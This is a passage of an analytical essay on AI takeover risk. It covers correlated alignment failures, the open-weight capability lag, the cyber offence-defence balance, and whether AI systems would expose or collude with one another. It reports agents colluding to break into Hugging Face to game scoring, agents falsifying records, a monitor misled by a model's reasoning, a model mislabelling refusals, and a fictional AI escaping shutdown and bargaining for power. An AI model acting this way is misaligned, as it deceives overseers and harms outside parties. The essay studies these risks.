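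To find out why the models acted as they did, Anthropic reran them from points in the original records with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real barely changed Mythos 5's behavior, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it.

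| Change to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company is real | 67% |
| A notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit instruction that access is prohibited | 0% |

So two models from the same developer did similar things for different reasons. Meta's comparison of its incident with the others is even weaker evidence about whether the models shared a flaw.

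Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate was 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An estimate that gives each developer a single alignment result would miss this variation. If developer A's newest system is well aligned but an older, misaligned one is still in wide use, the estimate should count A as a source of both aligned and misaligned systems.

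Anthropic's leading explanation for the differences between its models is reward hacking, though it hasn't confirmed this. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, none of eight production Claude models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. If this explanation is right, how correlated alignment failures are across developers will depend partly on how many developers leave exploitable tasks in their training.

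The investigation also found a small example of attacker and defender failing together. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Opus 4.8 on the Mythos 5 record, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of them.

### Who makes up the mix in late 2026

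The most capable models available to the public are closed, meaning that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run them and set the terms of use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, lag behind them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the time since a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

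The gap between open-weight and frontier models may be larger in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

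AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Suppose aligned closed systems reach some dangerous level of hacking ability on January 1. By Epoch AI's figure, defenders would have until July or August to find and repair weaknesses before anyone could download an equally capable model. By Raschka's general measure, they would have until early April. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, the closed systems would still be ahead when the downloadable model arrived, by a factor of about 1.7 with the shorter lag and 3 with the longer one.

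Raschka notes that companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. These could lengthen the head start, but only if the companies use them for defence or share them with people who do. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The end of the head start would be hard to reverse because nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model after discovering that it is misaligned. Users can also often undo safety training, so an open-weight model that was aligned at release may have thousands of misaligned variants.

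All of this assumes that the closed systems are the aligned ones. If D is one of the leading closed developers, the relevant gap is between D and A, B and C, not the three-month or six-month lag of open-weight models. If alignment failures were strongly correlated across the closed developers, the situation would be worse still, because the lag would then give misaligned systems a head start over everyone else.

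### Estimating the correlation

Current models can't take over, and none of these tests measures what a model would do with a real chance of success. Similar behaviour in a shared test doesn't show that two models have similar goals, as the reruns of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 illustrate. Two models with similar goals may also behave differently because one is better at recognising a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario, more often than any other model, and Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that this affected its behaviour.

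Better data could still narrow the range. Published averages are of little use because they don't show whether models fail in the same situations. Suppose A's and B's systems each misbehave in 20 out of 100 scenarios. If their failures are independent, both should misbehave in about four of the same scenarios. If both misbehave in 12, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.2²)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5. Researchers would need to choose the scenarios before seeing how any model behaves in them, and publish the results for each one.

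That would measure whether the systems share weak spots. A takeover estimate needs a slightly different measure, the rate at which two developers' attempts at alignment both fail. To estimate it, researchers could follow the nuclear engineers and count how many developers each flaw affects. If a behaviour in the table of five models above counts as a flaw when it occurs in at least a quarter of a model's runs, secret sabotage and wrong labels each affect one developer, record tampering affects four, and open interference with the experiment affects all five. Four flaws that researchers went looking for are far too few to support an estimate, but a record of every serious flaw over several generations of models could be enough.

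Developers could also test their own models quickly whenever a rival discovers a serious flaw, and publish the result whatever it is. The share of rivals with the same flaw would estimate the chance that one developer's model fails given that another's has. Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack was a test of this kind, and its production models passed. To learn which shared causes matter, researchers could train groups of small models that share only one thing, such as their data, their practice tasks or a parent model whose answers they copied, and see which of these makes the same flaws appear together.

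## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

A head start of a few months helps the aligned side only if defenders can repair enough weaknesses in that time. How much they must repair depends on the offence–defence balance, which researchers often express as a ratio. In the security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones's definition, the balance is 3:1 if a country must spend $3 million to defeat one that spends $1 million on defence.

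Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, object that the ratio may change as both sides spend more. In their example, a wall along half a border achieves little because an invader can go round it, so doubling its length gives much more than twice the protection. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940.

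They also think each kind of attack has its own offense-defense balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that even within cybersecurity the term has several meanings, including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. A takeover estimate needs a narrower measure, the chance that an attacker with a given share of resources gains lasting control.

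### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their idea to zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, each at random. The expected number of zero days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

because each flaw the attackers find has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one that the defenders missed. If there are ten flaws and each side finds three, attackers can expect 3 × 0.7, or 2.1 zero days.

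| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair all they find | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair half | 0.95 | 2.55 | 3.75 | 4.55 | 4.95 | 5 |

The first row of results is Garfinkel and Dafoe's case. Extra searching helps attackers at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side has found more than five flaws, extra searching helps defenders, because they have fewer left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated bug-finding to follow this pattern, other things being equal. They thought it would decisively favour defence in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

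The second row drops their assumption that a flaw is harmless once defenders find it. If defenders repair only a fraction *f* of the flaws they find, attackers can use *A*(1 − *fD*/*N*) flaws. When both sides search equally hard, this number peaks once each has found *N*/(2*f*) flaws. If *f* is half or less, both sides find every flaw before passing the peak, so more searching never reduces the number attackers can use.

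Defenders also do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. If both sides find the same five of ten flaws and defenders repair them all, attackers have none left, compared with an average of 2.5 if each side finds its five independently. The similarity between AI models that makes them poor checks on each other's forecasts could therefore help defenders. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that, as models improve, different searchers increasingly find the same flaws. But this also makes a flaw less likely to stay secret while defenders work on it.

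### What happened to software in 2026

Security researchers record publicly known flaws in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

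A steady 1.4% share of twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 670. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google also found that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. But officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in early November that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries.

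The percentage is also hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now add entries to the catalogue. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also reports that some organisations have been clearing old backlogs. Extra entries of this kind lower the percentage without making anyone safer.

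Some defenders now fix flaws much faster than before. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws within a single release cycle. All three have experienced engineers and an established way of sending fixes to users.

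### Repairs lag behind discoveries

Repair looks much slower in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which has used Claude models since April 2026 to search important software for flaws. The project's public ledger has become a test of whether AI helps defenders. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by November 2, only 217 of them marked as fixed in the ledger. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

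Comparing 217 with 37,966 exaggerates the gap. The larger number includes every possible flaw Claude suggested, before anyone checked it. Outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products.

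A fairer comparison uses the flaws that Anthropic has reported to software maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

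The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Many of the newer reports had arrived too recently for a fair test, but maintainers had had more than five months to patch the flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had patched only 39% of them, which is below the one-half threshold in the simple model. Anthropic may not hear about every repair, though. Other defenders may also do better, since open-source software often depends on a few volunteers.

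Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check findings, report them, and design and install fixes. Checking takes time partly because many reports are of little use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. AI can also help write fixes, but someone still has to make sure a fix doesn't break a hospital's or bank's systems.

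*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic long-run result matters only if organisations choose to spend money on defence. Those with old software and small security teams may never reach the point where more searching helps them. In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let an agent experiment, but a defender who does that on a live network may cause the failure she is trying to prevent.

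From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, because it no longer expects the flaws to stay secret for three months. The shorter deadline may push maintainers to act sooner, but if they miss it, attackers can use the published details to find the unfixed flaws.

Attackers can exploit newly published software flaws within a day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy servers that VulnCheck set up with flawed versions of OpenEMR, a health-record program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their entry in the CVE catalogue. Because the servers were decoys, the experiment measures how fast attackers act but not how many clinics they broke into.

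Defenders can get around the bottleneck by reducing a program's attack surface, which means removing or closing off parts that an attacker could reach, so that there is less to repair. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports on an Anthropic project covering 25 open-source programs and quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls this approach "the one thing that reliably works". In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, it lowers *N*, the total number of flaws. If each side finds five flaws and defenders repair all of theirs, cutting the total from ten to five reduces the expected number of zero days from 2.5 to zero.

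### The PHP emergency

Security researchers who audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency repairs on October 21. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the repairs. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

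By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Defenders had found the flaws first and had a fix ready. But a huge number of website owners each had to apply it urgently, and some of the best-prepared organisations decided it was safest to go partly offline.

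The case also shows why a low exploitation rate is not very reassuring. Every flaw is counted equally, so the two PHP flaws are just two out of more than 100,000, the same as two flaws in programs that hardly anyone uses. A misaligned system trying to take over might need only a few flaws as important as the PHP ones, used at the same time.

### The attackers are still people

In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. Organisations that neglected basic security had less room for error than before.

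This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that society will get warnings before a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about misaligned systems, because the attackers are people using AI as a tool. Criminals usually want money soon, so they attack whoever is easiest to rob and have little reason to save their best methods. A system with long-term aims might wait and save its best methods for later. If D's system had found 50 serious flaws and was keeping them for a single attack, the exploitation rate would be the same as it is now.

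Many of these attackers also have weaker models than the defenders do, which might not be true of D's system. And frontier models are improving quickly at hacking. On December 1, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the institute had not planted any flaw for the models to find.

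The 2026 record is better evidence about defenders than about attackers, because the same maintainers, companies and governments will have to install the repairs whoever attacks. If they take months to fix flaws that an AI has already described to them, anyone estimating containment shouldn't assume that A, B and C's systems could secure the world's software in weeks. The aligned systems might remove the delay if people trusted them enough to let them install repairs without waiting for approval.

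### Biology and physical infrastructure

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, heavy investment ends up favouring defence if defenders can stop attacks at any weak point they fully protect and can afford to protect every weak point. Software comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, because a good patch closes the flaw and a company can copy it to millions of machines for almost nothing.

Both conditions are harder to meet in biology. Identifying a dangerous virus doesn't protect anyone until someone has developed, produced and distributed a vaccine or treatment. An attacker can also choose among a vast number of possible diseases. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker model. If so, a lead of several months would be worth much less to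 aligned systems in biology than in cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on a study, also remarks that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity. Biology, unlike cybersecurity, has no large record of attacks and repairs to check these judgements against.

Buterin's air filters and germ-killing lamps are promising because they work without anyone having to identify the disease first. Like reducing a program's attack surface, installing them protects against many possible attacks. But people can't distribute them as quickly as software. They would have to manufacture and install enough of them before an attack, which might take years even with excellent AI advice.

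Power grids and water systems have the problems of both software and heavy equipment. Anthropic's shorter deadlines allow exceptions for critical infrastructure, because operators can't always repair it in 30 or 45 days. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Defenders do have some advantages, since they know where their equipment is and can disconnect some of it from the internet or keep manual controls.

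Against missiles, more investment on both sides may never start to favour defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula in which *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a chance *Q* of hitting. The expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If *P* is 50%, *Q* is 100% and there are two interceptors for every missile, an attack with ten missiles lands an average of 2.5 hits and one with a hundred lands 25. Doubling both sides' weapons always doubles the damage. Defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might be able to fill the sky around a small target, because they can hover and coordinate, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms could eventually become easier.

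An estimate that uses a single offence–defence balance for every domain would miss these differences. If winning in one domain can be enough for a takeover, as Otto and SammyDMartin argue, the probability of containment depends mostly on the worst-defended domain. Even if that is biology, cybersecurity matters, because an AI trying to make a pathogen or a fleet of drones would probably have to break into someone's computers to do it.

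### Fighting a rogue AI that has already spread

If prevention fails, people may have to fight an AI running on computers all over the world. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three ways the United States might respond. He limited his analysis to options the country could in theory carry out alone, quickly and worldwide, which leaves out slower, local or cooperative measures that might work better.

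One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Another country could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate, according to *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a summary of the RAND study. The pulses could also disable hospitals, power grids and the data centres running A, B and C's systems, which are some of people's best defenders.

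Shutting down the global internet would avoid the nuclear danger, but the internet was built to have no single off switch. Physically disconnecting it would mean disabling more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Switching off the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would not immediately stop machines that already know each other's addresses from communicating. A partial shutdown might hurt people more than it hurt an AI that had prepared for it.

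The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across the internet and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, though a more capable AI might outmanoeuvre them. "Hunter-killer" AIs would seek out and destroy the rogue AI. To do this well they would need dangerous amounts of autonomy, so people would risk creating a second rogue AI to stop the first. In the four-developer world, A, B and C already have systems capable of attempting this, which makes the option more plausible than it would be in a world without aligned AI.

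Governments would need to know whom they were fighting before they used any of these options. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because that would shape the international response. If copies of D's system attacked from servers in a rival country, the victims might blame that country and start a war with it. Aligned systems could help by tracing the attack, provided governments trusted their conclusions.

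The harm these options would do also makes it hard to use them in time. Suppose a global shutdown does a tenth as much harm as a takeover and has a 30% chance of stopping one. It is worth doing only if the chance of a takeover is otherwise more than one in three (0.1/0.3). Early in an attack, most governments would probably put the chance far lower and wait for better evidence. By the time they had it, the AI might have made enough copies and preparations to cut the shutdown's chance of success to 10%, which would make it worth doing only if a takeover were otherwise certain.

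## Would AI systems expose one another, collude or make deals?

For their strength to be useful, aligned systems must be able to trace attacks, work out which systems are misaligned, and get people to believe them. They must also avoid being drawn into cooperating with the systems they are supposed to stop.

An aligned system that reports a misaligned one may not be believed, because misaligned systems can make accusations too. Suppose the systems from developers A, B and C all report that D's system is misaligned, and D's system reports that the other three are. If aligned systems always recognise misaligned ones, and misaligned ones always cover for each other, then D's system is either the only misaligned one or the only aligned one. If each developer has a 30% chance of producing a misaligned system, and these failures are independent, there is an 84% chance that D's system is the only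 misaligned one. If failures have a correlation of one third, as in the beta-binomial model, the chance falls to 66%. Relying on the majority's report is therefore a poor way to identify misaligned systems if one flaw can affect most of them.

### Setting AI systems to check one another

Eric Drexler thinks AI safety researchers have neglected the option of using AIs to check each other. Many assume that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and so act as one. Drexler argues that whether they collude depends on how people arrange the systems. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse.

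People can reverse each of these conditions. They can use many systems with different training and give them opposing jobs, such as proposing a plan and looking for faults in it. They can also limit which systems can communicate, use each one for single decisions, and withhold information it doesn't need. Suppose 20 systems each have a 10% chance of exposing a plot. If the chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. If the 20 are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 10%. Drexler accepts that people may have to treat copies as a single source of information. He is mainly thinking of question-answering systems, and he claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion.

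Yudkowsky doubts that people could keep the systems' choices independent. If 20 AIs are much smarter than people and would all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is hubris to expect people to make them betray each other. Each AI could predict how the others think and cooperate with those likely to do the same. People couldn't take part in this cooperation because they can't predict the AIs well enough.

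AIs could collude without sharing a goal. Even if two AIs each wanted the whole universe, both would prefer getting rid of humans and tossing a coin for it to being switched off. But an AI could also ally with people against its rival. And if the two AIs come from different companies, they may not be able to inspect each other's workings, while each company can inspect its own system.

Yudkowsky concedes that people might keep weaker AIs from cooperating, but asks what those AIs could do to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use the weaker AIs to design and test defences, so that later systems could achieve little, whatever they planned. The two disagree about the offence–defence balance as well as collusion. Yudkowsky also thinks it is risky to build AIs that spy on each other, because such AIs have to think about minds and deception. He would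 rather build one that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem.

When aligned and misaligned systems coexist, Yudkowsky's argument applies mainly to the misaligned ones, since an aligned system wouldn't knowingly join a plot against people. But a system that behaves well on its own might still join a plot that others have started.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence on this comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a program using one particular flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible.

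OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task asked for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of them were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

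More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part in it. Agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others, sometimes after other agents pressured them.

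Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the message board instead. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1 in 400 chance of alerting someone, at least one alert would have been 95% likely.

But the agents weren't independent. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They communicated freely and had the same goal, so the incident met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. It is strong evidence that large numbers alone don't prevent collusion, but much weaker evidence on whether A's system would cover for D's. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. Developers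 could change that training and give agents an obvious way to report problems.

One small sign suggested that agents can restrain each other. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. However, the agent that objected had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

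The investigation also shows how hard it can be to trust an AI auditor. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them or colluded with the agents. The records weren't fully reliable either, because some agents had learned to falsify parts of them. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of such falsification, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people.

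An AI may also protect other AIs without communicating with them. Claude Opus 4.8 may have done this when it falsely labelled refusals in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues. It may have been defending the values behind the refusals rather than future models themselves, but either way it would have misled people relying on its judgement.

### Earlier messages on a wiki

*OpenAI* (Muncaster, 2026), a news report on the company's own account of the break-in, traces the agents' communication back to May. In early July, OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board while responding to a security incident, but agents had set up a new one by July 8. OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four kinds of misalignment behind the attack. If agents can do this, the mix of aligned and misaligned systems could change within hours, without anyone releasing a new model.

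The impossible hacking tasks can't explain all of this behaviour. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that agents with harmless web-search tasks had already left each other messages on several outside websites. One of these sites was a German wiki, and *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI called that incident a misalignment. The company acknowledged it only after outside researchers had published the story. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* reports that OpenAI then said more transparency about misalignment was needed.

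Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack, partly because someone visited it from the company's internet addresses just before the agents' activity stopped. If he is right, people at OpenAI had discovered the agents' behaviour but hadn't warned the public. Likewise, A's system could identify a danger and convince A's staff, but this would protect nobody else if A kept the finding secret.

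### A scenario in which two AIs audit each other

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a close rivalry between aligned and misaligned systems. The American company OpenBrain has a misaligned AI, Agent-4. Its competitor Elaris Labs has an aligned AI, Elara-3, and the Chinese company DeepCent has a misaligned one, Deep-1. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent asks Deep-1 to study the copy, but the two AIs cooperate instead. They make themselves dependent on each other so that neither can gain by betraying the other.

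After a leaked memo raises concerns about Agent-4, the US president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to evaluate each other. They run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 correctly becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has removed the clearest evidence from its records, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. Human experts find the results ambiguous but judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

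By then, copies have escaped. Agent-4 publishes itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it, and it gains access to their weapons. Deep-1, now upgraded and renamed Deep-2, gains similar influence in China.

The two misaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and they expect that chance to fall as Elara-3 improves. They therefore offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after Earth and the remaining quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts. The AIs then build a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and the secret division of space. The deal holds, and people survive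 and eventually settle other galaxies, but they permanently lose three-quarters of space.

Elara-3 has two advantages in the story: its claims are true, and people who believe them give it most of America's computing power. But being right doesn't settle the evaluation, and the shutdown comes too late. The evaluation might have worked better if Agent-4 had been unable to edit its own records.

In the Slowdown ending of AI 2027, the same group's earlier scenario, OpenBrain also discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, and Agent-4 doesn't resist. Kokotajlo now calls this lack of resistance a flaw, since a system that capable would probably find some way to fight. The new scenario gives OpenBrain closer rivals and has Agent-4 fight back, but its ending still came out much like the old one, which surprised its author. The idea of Consensus-1 came from AI 2027, so the similar endings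 aren't independent confirmation.

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is possible and internally consistent, but not how often such events would happen. The author says the deal could also plausibly collapse into world war, and that he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. He is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of his team, which is partly why Elara-3 is aligned at all. Kokotajlo finds the scenario a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. An analyst could use it to check that a model includes branches for failed audits and for deals, but would have to get the probabilities from elsewhere.

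### When a misaligned system would accept a deal

Suppose a misaligned system has a chance *q* of taking over. Success gives it all the world's resources, failure gives it none, and fighting costs nothing. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, an attempt is worth *q* of the total. A guaranteed share *s* is worth *s*. The system therefore prefers the deal when

*s* > *q*

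This is Buterin's deterrence argument again, except that people now improve the system's position by paying it.

At *q* = 10%, Agent-4 and Deep-2 together should accept any share above 10%. But if people also valued resources linearly and lost nothing by fighting, they would expect to keep 90% in a conflict and so would never offer more than 10%. A deal is possible only if fighting causes losses or people don't value resources linearly. In the scenario, people choose a guaranteed quarter of space over a 90% chance of all of it, which makes sense if they think a quarter is more than 90% as good as the whole. If winning a war would still destroy a fifth of what they care about, that threshold falls to 72%.

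Deals could also break up a conspiracy. Agent-4 was due to get a third of what the two misaligned AIs won, so its part in the plot was worth a third of 10%, or 3.3%. A guaranteed 4% for exposing Deep-2 would have been worth more. The more members a conspiracy has, the less each can expect and the smaller the offer needed to turn one of them. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that capable AIs would foresee such offers and bargain together, as they do in the scenario, where they get 75%.

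*Tales of takeover in CCF world*, an essay about a future in which AI advances quickly but without sudden jumps, describes a similar idea called "model amnesty". A company or government would reward any misaligned AI that turned itself in, so an AI that wanted paperclips might get a million of them. Researchers could then interview the AI, learn where its training went wrong and recall other copies of the same model. An amnesty would also avoid conflicting accusations, because the misaligned AI would identify itself. It wouldn't tempt an AI that could take over alone, but many early systems may have no better alternative than working for people under close supervision.

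### Trust and enforcement

Kokotajlo's main worry about an amnesty is that people would break their promise. AIs have no legal rights, and a frightened public might refuse to let a misaligned one keep running. If an AI thinks there is a chance *t* that people will keep their word, and expects nothing if they don't, it needs to be offered a share larger than *q*/*t*.

| Chance of taking over | Share needed if the AI fully trusts people | If it thinks they have a 50% chance of keeping their word | If it thinks they have a 20% chance |
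|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | No share is enough |

Kokotajlo therefore wants someone important to set up a framework that would guarantee such bargains. People could set it up before they know which systems are misaligned. Keeping small promises to today's models might also help, since later models could read that people had kept them.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, also points out that people may not know what an AI wants, though almost any AI could use money or computing power. But an AI could also use those to seize more power, so people should reward only cooperation they can verify, or delay the reward until they have better ways to check what the AI did. He is more optimistic about short-term rewards than about promises for the distant future. The size of the reward is a serious problem for AIs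 that have long-term goals and always want more, and these are the AIs most likely to attempt a takeover. A much smaller reward would satisfy an AI with modest or short-term wants. Carlsmith thinks such methods are most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent.

Both sides also need a reason to keep the deal when the balance of power changes. Suppose people promise a system 15% when its chance of taking over is 10%. If its chance later falls to 1%, people may regret being so generous. If it rises to 40%, the system will have more reason to attack. In the scenario, governments first enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and searching for hidden weapons, at great economic cost. Consensus-1 later takes over enforcement, but the AIs designed it, and many governments that rely on it don't know about the secret deal.

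Willingness to make deals with AI systems could also encourage threats. Agent-4 and Deep-2 build up weapons partly to improve their bargaining position, and any system that expected people to offer it more if it had a better chance of taking over would have a reason to raise that chance. An amnesty for systems that come forward before they have any weapons has much less of this problem.

### Whether a bargained share counts as a takeover

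Whether a deal amounts to a takeover depends on who ends up in control. An AI that turns itself in for a data centre and electricity hasn't taken over, because people still make the important decisions and could cut off the power. But if a deal gave an AI a permanent veto over human governments, that would effectively be a takeover, even if the AI got only 10% of the world's resources.

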